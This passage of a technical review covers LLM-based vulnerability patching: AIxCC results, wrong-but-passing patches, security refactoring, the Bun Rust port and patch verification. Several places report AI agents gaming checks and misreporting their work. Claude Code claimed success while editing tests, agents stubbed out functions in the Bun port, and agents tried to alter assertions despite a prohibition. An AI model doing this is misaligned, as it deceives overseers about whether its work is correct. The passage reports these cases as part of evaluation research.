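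All four designs worked on the same 19 Java vulnerabilities from AIxCC. For each one, they received the PoC, the tests and the code change that introduced the flaw. A fix succeeded if it stopped the PoC and passed the tests.

| Design | Solved with GPT-5 | Solved with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Median tokens per solved task (GPT-5 / Sonnet 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 12 | 10 | 8,000 / 37,000 |
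| Single agent | 12 | 13 | 10,000 / 95,000 |
| Several agents | 13 | 8 | 92,000 / 111,000 |
| Claude Code | not tested | 16 | 179,000 |

Tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, determine the cost. The medians come from the researchers' figures for individual tasks, which omit two tasks that at most one configuration solved.

Claude Code did best, but it solved only three more of the 19 tasks than the single agent, which could easily be due to chance. The case for using several agents is even weaker. Compared with a single agent, they solved one more task with GPT-5, using about nine times as many tokens, and five fewer with Sonnet 4.5. Most of the extra tokens went to repeated attempts at hard problems. An easy fix took 5 agent calls, while a ZooKeeper bug took 60.

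That ZooKeeper bug is also a reason to keep more than one design available. Malformed server addresses sent the program into an endless loop. Claude Code made one change, decided that was enough and stopped without trying every PoC. The multi-agent system with GPT-5 kept going and found a valid patch. Claude Code reported success on all 19 tasks, including three where its patch failed the tests or it had edited the test files. Whoever runs such an agent should have a separate program do the final checks, using a clean copy of the tests.

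Xu and colleagues conclude that a system's design matters more than its model. Team Atlanta found that the model mattered more when it compared ten combinations of agent software and model in February 2026. But its agents were all general coding agents, so they differed much less in design than Xu and colleagues' systems did. The choice of model seems to matter most once the agent can search freely and run its own tests.

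#### Combining agents

An ensemble runs several agents on the same flaw so that one may succeed where another fails. Team Atlanta's system had eight agents. It patched 31 of 43 vulnerabilities in the AIxCC final and repaired 84 of 92 in the team's own test.

*PatchIsland* reports that the order in which the agents run matters. Some agents were quick but tended to delete the faulty function or make it return early, and such patches could pass when a project had few tests. If all the agents had started together and the first passing patch had been accepted, it would often have come from one of these. The system therefore ran the more reliable agents first and moved on only when one failed. It also ran agents that relied on different AI companies in parallel, so that one company's usage limits wouldn't stall all the work.

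A model can also pick the best of several plausible patches. In its 2026 experiments, Team Atlanta gave the selecting model only the candidate patches and a warning that some might be wrong. The selected patches were at least as good overall as those of the best single agent, and usually better. Three candidates worked best on average, and adding more raised the cost without reliably helping. The team thinks comparing patches helps because one that merely hides a crash looks worse beside one that fixes the cause.

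#### Patching without a PoC

Some flaws are easy to see in the code but hard to trigger. Three AIxCC finalists, Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse, let their systems patch these flaws without a PoC. These patches can't be tested by replaying a failing input, so one based on a mistaken diagnosis can easily pass the checks. The teams limited how many such patches they submitted and delayed submitting them in case a PoC turned up. Theori waited at least 45 minutes.

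These three teams had the lowest patch accuracy in the final, between 23% and 33%. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the errors by Theori and Fuzzing Brain to bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges, probably caused by poor removal of duplicates. Patching by pattern can work well. The networking program Shadowsocks had five overflows of the same kind in one large function. Three teams fixed overflows for which they had no PoC, because their systems recognised the pattern and repaired every instance.

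### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

AIxCC is the largest test so far of finding and patching flaws without human help. DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, ran it from 2023 to 2025. A semifinal cut 42 teams to seven, and the final ran for about 143 hours in August 2025. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models, and no team used up either.

The organisers prepared 53 challenges from real open-source projects and scored 48 of them. The scored challenges contained 63 planted flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. Most of the flaws were new, though modelled on historical bugs, so that language models couldn't have seen the answers in training. In 16 of the scored challenges a system had to search a whole project, and in the other 32 it examined a recent change to the code.

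The scoring reflected how much work a submission would save a developer. A PoC earned up to 2 points, a patch up to 6, and a correct judgement of whether a static-analysis warning was real up to 1. A bundle, which grouped a PoC, patch or warning that belonged to the same flaw, earned up to 7 points, but a wrong grouping lost up to 7. The value of PoCs, patches and judgements gradually fell to half by the deadline. Inaccurate teams also lost part of their score, about 6% on a challenge where half their submissions were right and 13% where only 40% were.

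| Team | System | Final score | Correct patches submitted | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Atlantis | 392.8 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | Buttercup | 219.4 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 |
| Theori | RoboDuck | 210.7 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 14 of 60 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | Artiphishell | 135.9 | 11 of 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | 105.0 | 3 of 4 | $39,800 |
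| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 |

Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom belonged to Team Atlanta, found that system stability explained most of the gap, rather than better repair techniques. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on and then almost stopped scoring, probably because of a challenge based on Wireshark, a network analyser, whose compiled test programs filled about a terabyte of disk. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points to a submission bug. Team Atlanta's system also failed silently on every challenge from one Java project.

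These diagnoses are partly guesswork, because the teams sent the organisers only selected records, but they do mean that the ranking is a poor guide to which team had the best patching method. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably ran ordinary fuzzing and a basic patching agent would have finished in the top three. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before accuracy penalties, but lost 16.3 points to them and dropped to third.

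Fuzzing worked much better on C than on Java. When the researchers later ran a standard fuzzer on the 63 flaws, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours for each test program, it found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Java programs often expect structured input such as XML, which random changes tend to break. Many of the Java flaws also made the program hang or run out of memory, and fuzzers handle both badly. Six of the finalists each found between 7 and 16 flaws that this fuzzing missed, probably because of their language models. The models were especially useful when they had access to a recent code change, or when an input had to satisfy a rule that they could infer from the code.

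Hangs were also hard to repair. Every finalist failed to fix the same seven Java flaws, as did both agents the researchers tested afterwards. Four of the seven were infinite loops. Most patching systems start from a crash stack, but a program that hangs leaves little evidence of where it went wrong.

The systems also found 25 flaws that nobody had planted, and they patched 12 of them. One patch, for the PDF library PDFBox, later turned out to be identical to the fix the project's maintainer adopted.

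### Patches that pass the checks and are wrong

In the test that Zhang and colleagues ran after the contest, 38% of Claude Code's plausible patches were wrong. They gave the same 63 flaws to MultiRetrieval, a second general agent that searches the code and writes a patch. The experts rejected 26 of its 57 plausible patches, or 46%. Both agents received a PoC and the crash report for every flaw.

Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits were among the more accurate finalists, with 16% and 21% of their submitted patches wrong, respectively. The comparison somewhat favors the finalists, since they patched only flaws they had found and could choose what to submit. None of Shellphish's patches were wrong, but it submitted only 11, after strict filtering that included fuzzing each patched program for five minutes.

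The reviewers sorted the general agents' mistakes into five kinds:

- **Wrong root cause:** In PDFBox, agents stopped an infinite loop by setting a fixed limit on the number of repetitions, without correcting the reason it never ended.
- **Incomplete fix:** PDFBox also had an XML parser that an attacker could trick into opening outside files. An agent tightened the parser's settings but left out a critical one.
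- **Changed behaviour:** A file-compression library needed to reject archive links that pointed outside the target folder. A patch rewrote the links as absolute paths, altering legitimate archives.
- **New bug:** In systemd, which manages services on Linux, a patch removed a call that freed memory, so the program leaked it.
- **Missing knowledge of the project:** In Wireshark, agents confused the length that a network packet claims to have with the length the program has verified. An attacker controls the claimed length.

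Models have improved since then. In the February 2026 comparison, Team Atlanta ran its ten combinations on the same 63 flaws, with up to three attempts at each, and reviewed the results by hand. The best combination fixed about 45 correctly, up from 33 for Claude Code with the older model. About 20% of its plausible patches were still wrong, compared with about 40% for the least reliable combination.

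Across all ten, the reviewers found 145 wrong patches. The most common fault, in 55 patches, was changing the program's normal behaviour. For instance, several agents added a correct null check but then made the function return early, skipping work it still had to do. Another 38 patches treated the symptom rather than the cause, and 28 had a guard that was too weak, like the one in the GPAC example. In four cases the reviewers couldn't agree whether the patch was wrong.

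## Refactoring code to remove a whole class of vulnerability

In the AIxCC final, three teams fixed several overflows of the same kind in Shadowsocks by patching each one individually. A developer could still make the same mistake in the next function. A security refactoring changes the program's structure so that the mistake is hard to make anywhere.

A security refactoring can't preserve all of a program's behaviour, because that behaviour includes letting attacks succeed. *Domain-Specific LLMs-Based Refactoring Techniques for Software Vulnerabilities* (Ananbeh, 2025) therefore defines refactoring more broadly, to include changes to what the program does at run time. As with a correct patch, legitimate inputs should still work and attacks should fail. The difficult inputs are ones the developers didn't plan for but someone now relies on.

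### File access behind one function

Suppose the shop's application has 20 functions that open files whose names come from customers, such as invoices, delivery labels and photos of damaged goods. One of them is:

```python
def get_invoice(name):
    return open("/srv/shop/invoices/" + name, "rb")
```

A customer who asks for `../../../etc/passwd` gets the server's list of user accounts, because each `..` moves up one folder. This is path traversal, and the other 19 functions have the same flaw. The refactoring moves all file access behind one new function:

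```python
from pathlib import Path

def open_inside(folder, name):
    base = Path(folder).resolve()
    path = (base / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(base):
        raise PermissionError("outside the allowed folder")
    return open(path, "rb")

def get_invoice(name):
    return open_inside("/srv/shop/invoices", name)
```

The `resolve` call works out every `..` and follows symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to a file or folder elsewhere. The function opens `2031.pdf`, which resolves to `/srv/shop/invoices/2031.pdf`, but refuses the attack's path, which resolves to `/etc/passwd`.

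The function has to resolve the path before checking it, because the attacker's unresolved path still begins with `/srv/shop/invoices` and could pass the check. It also has to compare whole folder names, because `../invoices-old/7.pdf` resolves to `/srv/shop/invoices-old/7.pdf`, which starts with the same characters as the allowed folder but is outside it.

The refactoring may unexpectedly block access to some old invoices. If the engineers once moved the 2019 invoices to a bigger disk and left a symbolic link behind, customers will no longer be able to open them until the engineers explicitly allow the second disk. The engineers wouldn't find this problem by reading `get_invoice`, but they would find it by running a test that opens an old invoice.

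| | Patch the reported function | Patch all 20 functions | Refactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions to edit or add | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Copies of the check to review | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Functions left without a check | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for a 21st function | None | Its author's memory | A rule against calling `open` directly |

The refactoring takes one more edit than patching every function, so the saving is in review. If each hand-written check has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of 20 is wrong is

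$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64,$$

compared with 5% for a single shared check. On the other hand, a mistake in the shared check exposes all 20 functions, so the average number of exposed functions is one either way. The refactoring is safer because reviewers can give one check the time they would have spread over 20. Later corrections are also cheaper. For example, an attacker who can write to the folder might swap in a symbolic link between the check and the opening of the file. Closing that gap takes one edit instead of 20.

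To stop the flaw from returning, the engineers can add a static-analysis rule that rejects any new code calling `open` outside `open_inside`. The rule also has to cover Python's other ways of reading a file, or a developer will eventually use one of them.

### Validating, encoding and replacing calls

The new file function is a form of central input validation, in which one piece of code checks input before the rest of the program receives it. Ananbeh gives the example of a rule that usernames must be 3 to 15 characters long and contain only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens. Such a rule can lock out existing customers whose usernames break it, such as "Zoë", which has an accented letter, so engineers should test it on the stored usernames before switching it on.

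Ananbeh also works through CVE-2021-44228, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j. If an application logged text containing a certain lookup instruction, Log4j would contact the server named in the instruction and could run code from there. An attacker only had to put the instruction in a browser header. In Ananbeh's refactored version, the lookup code checks the server against a list of allowed hosts and the returned object against a list of allowed classes. Because the library makes these checks, applications that use it don't have to filter everything they log.

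Validation works poorly for text that may legitimately contain special characters, such as a product review with a `<` in it. Safe output encoding leaves the stored text unchanged and converts the special characters when the program writes the text out. In a web page, `<script>` becomes `&lt;script&gt;`, which the browser displays as text instead of running. The right encoding depends on the destination, since HTML, web addresses and JavaScript treat different characters as special. Teams can build in this protection by using page templates that encode every value unless a developer asks for the raw text.

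A third transformation replaces dangerous calls with safer ones. An engineer might switch from building database queries by joining strings to using parameterised queries, which send the customer's input separately from the command. Some replacements affect stored data. If the shop moves its password hashing from MD5, which is too fast to resist guessing, to bcrypt, then bcrypt can't verify the old hashes. The code has to keep checking those with MD5 until each customer next logs in, or customers will have to reset their passwords.

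Where a well-tested replacement exists, it is better than a hand-written check. Ananbeh's refactoring for integer overflow inserts this line before adding `a` and `b`:

```java
if (Integer.MAX_VALUE - a < b)
    throw new ArithmeticException("Integer overflow");
```

It works when `a` is the largest possible integer, 2,147,483,647, and `b` is 1. But when `a` is −1 and `b` is 5, the subtraction overflows to −2,147,483,648, which is less than 5, so the program reports an overflow instead of returning 4. Java's built-in `Math.addExact` handles both cases correctly.

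### Translating to a memory-safe language

*Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) attributes roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows to memory errors. The most thorough way to prevent these errors through refactoring is to translate the program into a language such as Rust. Rust's compiler rejects code that could use memory after releasing it, and the compiled program checks array bounds as it runs. Developers can bypass these protections only in blocks they mark `unsafe`.

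#### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Its developers wrote it in Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. They ran their tests with AddressSanitizer on every change and fuzzed Bun continuously, but kept finding bugs where it used memory after freeing it, freed memory twice or never freed it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator Jarred Sumner, describes how Anthropic's Claude ported all 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days that May. Anthropic owns Bun, so this is a company's account of its own model.

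Sumner wanted the Rust code to match the Zig code closely and to leave improvements for later. He and Claude first wrote a guide to translating common Zig patterns, and agents worked out how long each stored value had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents worked at once. One agent wrote each piece, and at least two others, who saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, looked for reasons it was wrong. In one case, they caught code that would have freed the same memory twice. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, agents replaced difficult functions with empty stubs, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

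Sumner used Bun's existing test suite to check that the port behaved like the original. The tests were in TypeScript, so they could run against both versions. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the port after every test had passed on six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

The port still introduced 19 known regressions, which the test suite presumably missed and the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a statement that updated a list was inside an assertion, a check that developers add to catch their own mistakes. Zig ran the statement in every build. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from release builds, so the update ran for developers but not for users.

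Another regression shows how Rust limits the damage from a mistake. The agents had copied an off-by-one error from the Zig code, and a wrong limit elsewhere in the port made it reachable. The Rust program stopped with an error. The Zig builds for Linux and macOS had no bounds checks, so they would have written past the end of an array.

About 4% of the new code is in `unsafe` blocks, which the compiler's guarantees don't fully cover. Many of these blocks are needed to call C and C++ libraries. The port is in real use, however. In July, Willison (2026) found the names of its Rust source files inside an installed copy of Claude Code.

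The model usage would have cost around $165,000 at public prices, or 31 cents a line. Wallach quotes an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines by hand, which is $1,000 a line. The comparison makes the port look cheaper than it was, because the 31 cents excludes Sumner's time and the years of work behind the test suite.

#### DARPA's TRACTOR programme

TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) is an attempt to automate this for C programs in general. According to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*, the aim is code as good as a skilled Rust developer would write, and a team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the results. Work began in June 2025 with six teams. Barrett-Wilt's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025) reports that one team, from four universities, received $5 million. In 2026 Wallach, who manages the programme, thought it was too early to say which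 team was ahead.

The most recent detailed results come from Intel, a participant. In *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) translated 80 small C projects of 150 to 3,000 lines each, which the evaluators chose to test difficult uses of memory. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 73 of the translations passed all their tests. The number rose to 75 when the tool could run the tests during translation and retry after a failure. With GPT-5.4, the same change raised the number from 63 to 70.

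The Intel team also tried translating a much larger program, a command-line tool built on the Git library libgit2, and deliberately left out its tests. The result was about 116,000 lines of Rust that compiled with no `unsafe` blocks, but the `git blame` command crashed immediately. One cause was that the program compared two memory addresses when it should have compared their contents. This comparison was memory-safe but always gave the wrong answer. The translation had also left several file functions as stubs. With another model's help, a developer got the official benchmark running in eight hours, for about $6.50 in model usage.

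Wallach considers producing evidence that the translated program is equivalent to the original harder than translating it, partly because old programs often lack good tests. It also isn't always clear what equivalence should mean. In one of his examples, a C program copies a password into an 8-byte buffer next to a flag that records whether the password was right. A long enough wrong password overwrites the flag and makes the program print "Welcome!", which a good translation has to prevent.

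Missing tests may become less of an obstacle. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write equivalence tests for 68 of the C libraries, at a median cost of $4.20 each. The tests exercised an average of 88% of the code's branches and guided translation as well as the expert-written tests did.

Memory safety would not prevent many of the flaws in the shop's application. A Rust version of `get_invoice` that joined the same strings would also open `/etc/passwd`, and a Rust program can still send a customer's text to the database as a command.

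### VulnFixAI and the limits of scanner results

Ananbeh applied eight refactorings by hand to 21 open-source Java projects and scanned the projects before and after with Snyk, a commercial vulnerability scanner. The number of findings fell from 2,879 to 335, or by 88%, although the abstract gives 89%.

Ananbeh did not try to fix the remaining 335 findings, of which 194 were in test code and 141 came from third-party libraries. By this count, the refactorings removed every finding in the projects' own production code. A perfect result on more than 2,500 findings is probably due more to the measure than to the refactorings.

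Ananbeh then built VulnFixAI, which automates three of the eight refactorings:

- checking input against a list or pattern of allowed values
- encoding output
- verifying outside code and data before use, for example by comparing a downloaded file's checksum with the expected one

The tool combines them with a version of Llama 3.2, a small language model, that Ananbeh trained further on vulnerable Java code. The training data consisted of 10,000 snippets from 907 GitHub projects, which the static analyser CodeQL had flagged. Two researchers checked a sample of 1,000 by hand. Ananbeh applied the three refactorings to the snippets and used CodeQL again to judge the results, so the model learned from fixes that passed a scan. It may have seen only 480 examples, because the thesis lists 60 training steps with eight examples in each.

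On 20 other projects with publicly known vulnerabilities, VulnFixAI scored 89% for "effectiveness", the share of vulnerabilities it both found and fixed. ChatGPT-4 scored 74%, and Llama without the extra training scored 59%. These figures may be unreliable, because the thesis gives the total number of vulnerabilities as 1,897 in one place and 2,362 in another. It also lists as one of the tool's successes a line that looks up a file's status, which other models classified as harmless, perhaps correctly.

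A scanner that checks only whether an insecure pattern is gone can overstate how many repairs succeeded. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns that Separate Human* (Rashidi, July 2026) tested open-weight models on repairing 21 short programs, each with one planted flaw. A repair counted only if the insecure pattern was gone and the expected defence was present. Of 131 repairs, 77% passed. In another 16%, the model removed the insecure pattern without adding the defence, for example by deleting the MD5 call and storing the password as plain text.

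A scanner that looked only for the insecure patterns would have passed 93% of the repairs, but about one in six of those lacked the defence. If the same proportion held for Ananbeh's refactorings, the real fall would be about 73% instead of 88%. This is only an illustration, because Ananbeh made the changes by hand and Snyk can do more than match text. Rashidi's test also relied on text patterns, so it may have passed some insecure repairs and failed some good ones.

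This could happen with the shop's files. Suppose a scanner warns about paths built with `+`, and a model changes the line to `open(os.path.join("/srv/shop/invoices", name), "rb")`. The warning disappears, but `../../../etc/passwd` still works. `/etc/passwd` now works too, because `os.path.join` discards the folder when the name starts with a slash. The new version is therefore worse than the original, which would have looked for that file inside the invoices folder.

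The models in Rashidi's study did best where one call could replace another. They fixed 27 of 28 SQL injections, but only 2 of 7 path traversals in Python, where they had to add a check the program lacked. A function like `open_inside` should make later repairs easier for a model, because it could then fix a path traversal by swapping one call for another.

### When a patch is the better choice

If attackers are already using a flaw, the fix can't wait for a refactoring. The shop's engineers could add a check to `get_invoice` within an hour, then refactor all 20 functions over the following weeks and delete the temporary check.

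Weak tests are another reason to hold back, because a refactoring changes code that currently works and can create a vulnerability, as one did in FFmpeg. Ananbeh also cites work by Abid and colleagues on 30 open-source projects, in which refactoring for code quality often went together with worse security. A team without good tests should write some first or settle for a small patch. (The next section covers how to test behaviour.)

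Some changes are too large for anyone to review properly. The port of Bun added more than a million lines. Sumner read much of the code alongside the original and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies, but he didn't read every line. He could accept that risk for his own project, but a volunteer maintainer would have good reason to refuse such a change from a stranger.

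Splitting the work into steps makes review easier. Intel's tool translates one function or data structure at a time, then runs any existing tests on the mixed C and Rust program before continuing. Sumner preferred to port everything at once, because a gradual port needs temporary code to connect the two languages.

Rewriting a program by hand can also take much longer than planned. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how developers keep adding features to the old program, which the new one then has to match, so a nine-month estimate can turn into two years. An 11-day port largely avoids this problem, though getting it ready for release takes longer. Sumner merged the Rust version on 14 May, and in early July Bun's team was still offering it to the public only as a preview.

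## Testing whether a fix is right

The Rust port of Bun passed its whole test suite and still contained regressions, and most security patches get far fewer checks. The table lists eight kinds of check, roughly from weakest to strongest, with the unchecked copy in the chatbot's model-file library as the example. The file format allows layer names of up to 64 bytes, and the PoC contains one of 80 bytes. Each wrong patch in the table would probably pass every check in the rows above it.

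| Check | A wrong patch it should catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The code builds | Uses a misspelt constant | Compile time |
| The PoC no longer works | Rejects only names over 100 bytes | A working PoC |
| Variants of the PoC fail too | Rejects only names of exactly 80 bytes | Minutes of fuzzing |
| Project tests pass | Rejects every name | Running the tests, if there are any |
| Outputs match a trusted version | Rejects 64-byte names, which the format allows | Legitimate inputs and a version to compare with |
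| Fuzzing the patched program finds nothing | Checks layer names but not the names of settings | A harness, and minutes to days of machine time |
| A language model approves | Cuts long names to 64 bytes, so two layers can end up with the same name | Model usage, and review of its mistakes |
| Formal proof within bounds | Stores the length in 16 bits before checking it, so 65,600 becomes 64 | A precise property and an expert's time |

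The later checks don't replace the earlier ones. A patch that rejects every file would pass any amount of fuzzing and could also be proved memory-safe.

### From building to passing the tests

Some patches fail before the code can be compiled. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) reports that when eight models had one try each, only 62.5% of their patches could be applied to the source code. Some contained explanatory prose or an ellipsis where code should have been. Most patches could be applied after the models were given the patch tool's error message.

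A correctly patched program may still exit with an error when it rejects a malicious file, so an error when replaying the PoC doesn't always mean the fix failed. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) therefore uses scripts that report a failure only for the crash linked to the flaw. It also runs each PoC ten times, which helps catch flaws that appear only sometimes, though ten runs would often miss a flaw that appears once in 20.

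A fuzzer can use the proof of concept (PoC) as a starting point for generating variants. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a fuzzer that follows the PoC's path through the program and then leaves it at some branch. In ten minutes, this fuzzer produced a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, compared with 4 from an ordinary fuzzer. These variants stay close to the original path, so they can miss a second route to the same flaw.

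A project's existing tests often fail to catch bad patches. Le and colleagues ran three generations of Claude on 112 old bugs from 84 projects. Between 95% and 97% of the patches passed the existing tests, with little difference between models. Pass rates were much lower on the tests that the projects' developers had added with their own fixes.

One of the bugs was in PHP's `range()` function, which lists the values between two endpoints. It crashed on `range(9.9, [])` because it treated the empty array as text. The developers fixed how the function distinguishes numbers from text. A more defensive patch throws an error unless both endpoints are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass the old tests, but the defensive one fails the developers' new test because it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept.

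With Claude Opus 4.7, the patches stopped the PoC for 90.2% of the bugs and passed the developers' tests for 60.7%. Such tests are useful for measuring a tool on old bugs, but they can't help with a new vulnerability because nobody has fixed it yet.

### Comparing outputs with a trusted version

Another way to test behaviour is to compare the patched program with a trusted version on the same legitimate inputs. For an old bug, the trusted version can be one with a known good fix. For a new bug, *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) uses the vulnerable program itself, on inputs that don't make it crash.

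For example, OpenSC, a smart-card program, converted a name to a number and used it as an array index without checking the upper limit. One wrong patch added the limit but treated the conversion function's return value of zero as a failure, when it means success, and so rejected every valid name. The patch compiled, stopped the proof-of-concept exploit and passed the project's tests. Running both versions on any valid name exposes the mistake, because the original program creates a file and the patched one doesn't. In a test that included 251 patches with changed behaviour, comparing the two versions in this way raised the share caught from 6% to 64%.

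Comparing a patched program with the old one can mislead, because the old program's behaviour may itself be wrong. Another OpenSC flaw made the program use memory after releasing it when a certain call returned zero. The developers' fix also made the program stop when the call returned a negative error code, which the old version had ignored. The comparison flags this correct fix, so a difference is a reason for someone to review the patch, but not enough to reject it.

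### Fuzzing the patched program

Engineers get variants of the PoC by fuzzing the unpatched program. They can also fuzz the patched program to find crashes that the patch introduced and other routes to the original flaw. For the model-file library, they would need a harness that covers both parsers, or the fuzzer would never reach the unprotected one.

Fuzzing of this kind still misses wrong outputs. Shen and colleagues ran agents' patches on legitimate inputs and found that 95.7% on average caused no new sanitizer errors, but only 75.5% produced the right output. Checking only for crashes would therefore have missed most of the changes in behaviour.

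### A language model as judge

A model can check a patch for problems that no test covers, such as whether shortening a name breaks the file format. Sarker and Lahiri used a model to look for inputs on which the old and patched programs would behave differently. It caught 79% of the patches that changed behaviour, more than running the programs did, but this method can also report differences that don't exist.

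Using several judges helps less than it might seem. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Deininger and Slany in which model judges agreed with one another but not with the results of running the code. *CWE-bench* itself used panels of judges only to improve its automatic checks. Each judge could build and attack its own copy of the patched program. When a panel and the automatic check disagreed, a person worked out which was wrong. Some checks were too lenient, and others rejected correct patches that were built differently from the reference fix. This seems the best use for a judge, since a test that runs code can then confirm its objection.

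### Formal proof within bounds

Bounded model checking searches every possible input at once, but only up to a fixed number of steps. A tool translates the program into a logical formula and adds the claim that something goes wrong. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC*, a survey of one such tool written partly by its developers, describe the steps: unroll the program $k$ times, negate the safety property, and pass the result to a solver. In symbols, the solver looks for states $s_0, \dots, s_k$ that satisfy

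$$\mathrm{start}(s_0) \wedge \bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1} \mathrm{step}(s_i, s_{i+1}) \wedge \bigvee_{i=0}^{k} \neg\,\mathrm{safe}(s_i).$$

Any solution is a counterexample, which often translates directly into a proof of concept. If there is no solution, the program is safe for every input for up to $k$ steps.

The simplified GPAC code from earlier shows what this adds. With only the guard at the allocation, the solver looks for 32-bit values such that

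$$\mathit{tag\_size} \le 2^{32} - 11, \quad \mathit{need} = \mathit{tag\_size} + 10, \quad \mathit{used} + n > \mathit{need},$$

where the last sum doesn't wrap around. One solution is the earlier file with a tag size of 1,000, which gets past the guard and overflows the buffer.

Suppose the engineer replaces that guard with the check at the copy, `if (n > need - used) return error;`. The solver can still find a counterexample. With `need` at 4, `used` at 700 and `n` at 400, the subtraction wraps around to 4,294,966,600 and the copy goes ahead. This can happen only if the buffer already holds more than its size. If the rest of the program rules that out, the engineer can add `used <= need` as an assumption, which leaves no counterexample among the $2^{96}$ combinations of the three inputs, so the copy is safe. Otherwise, the patch needs another check.

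The proof holds only within its bound and under its assumptions. The FFmpeg flaw occurred only when a frame had tens of thousands of slices, so a check that unrolled the loop 100 times would have missed it. A technique called k-induction can sometimes remove the bound by proving that if the property holds for any $k$ steps in a row, it also holds for the next.

Language models now write repairs and use a checker's reports to revise them. *Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification* (2024) describes a loop in which a model receives the source code and the checker's report, writes a repair, and gets the new report if the repair fails. *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to the hardware code of RISC-V processors. In one case, a model couldn't repair a planted bug until the researchers showed it an assertion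 that had failed in the checker. The model then found and fixed the bug without being told where it was.

Other systems have the model prepare the proof. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that reads four bytes from an address it receives. The agent proposes the condition that the address must not be empty. The checker finds an address with fewer than four readable bytes after it, so the agent tightens the condition to require four. The checker can then prove that the function is safe as long as every caller meets the condition. The system can check that callers inside the program meet it, but it can't check outside programs that use the function.

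To check one function, a model checker needs a proof harness, which supplies unknown inputs and stands in for the rest of the program. *HarnessLLM* (2026) has an AI model write these for Rust. In *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim, 2026), an agent wrote them for three old bugs in curl and libuv, two widely used C projects. In each bug, an assertion in the code could fail. The checker, CBMC, found all three failures in the old versions. With a limit of five minutes per run, it proved the repaired libuv code safe but returned "unknown" for both curl fixes. The libuv assertion had been off by one, so the developers had fixed the assertion rather than the code it checked.

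The agents sometimes tried to change the developers' assertions, even though the researchers had prohibited this. An agent that can edit the assertions can prove almost anything, so someone else has to control them. For now, a proof like this is most practical for a small function with a clear rule, such as a copy that must stay inside its buffer.

### PatchBench

SEC-bench is a set of 300 repair tasks in C and C++ that counts a patch as successful if it stops one proof-of-concept exploit. Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of them. They suspected that agents were suppressing crashes or remembering the developers' published fixes, so they built PatchBench, released in September 2026, to make both harder.

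#### The mruby example

One SEC-bench task is CVE-2022-1276, a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. mruby's compiler turns source code into bytecode, which a virtual machine runs. If a call has up to 14 arguments, the compiler places each one in its own register. If it has 15 or more, the compiler must pack them into an array in a single register. The virtual machine uses the number of arguments to determine which way they are stored.

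Suppose a program assigns a value to part of a string, using 13 ordinary arguments and a keyword argument. The keyword argument and the assigned value bring the total to 15. The compiler should start packing arguments into an array when there are 13 ordinary ones, but the faulty line sets the threshold at 14, so the compiler leaves them unpacked. The virtual machine counts 15 and treats the first argument as the address of an array. It then reads memory it shouldn't, and the crash stack shows only the virtual machine.

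The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. An agent's patch instead checks at the crash site whether the first argument is an array. This stops the PoC, but similar assignments to part of an array still crash because they go through code without the check. Worse, an array such as `[1, 2]` as the first argument passes the check. The virtual machine then treats 1 and 2 as the complete list of arguments, and the program continues with a wrong result and no error.

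This was common. In 92 SEC-bench tasks, the developers' fix was outside the functions on the crash stack. In 64% of these, Codex's patch changed a function on the stack and still passed the PoC.

#### DiffBLEU and memorisation

To look for remembered fixes, the researchers measured how closely each agent's patch resembled the developers' patch. An ordinary text comparison would miss a copied fix with a new comment or error message. Their measure, DiffBLEU, ignores comments, treats all literal values alike and keeps added lines separate from removed ones. It combines four scores between 0 and 1:

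$$\mathrm{DiffBLEU} = 0.3B + 0.3B_w + 0.2M_{\mathrm{ast}} + 0.2M_{\mathrm{df}}.$$

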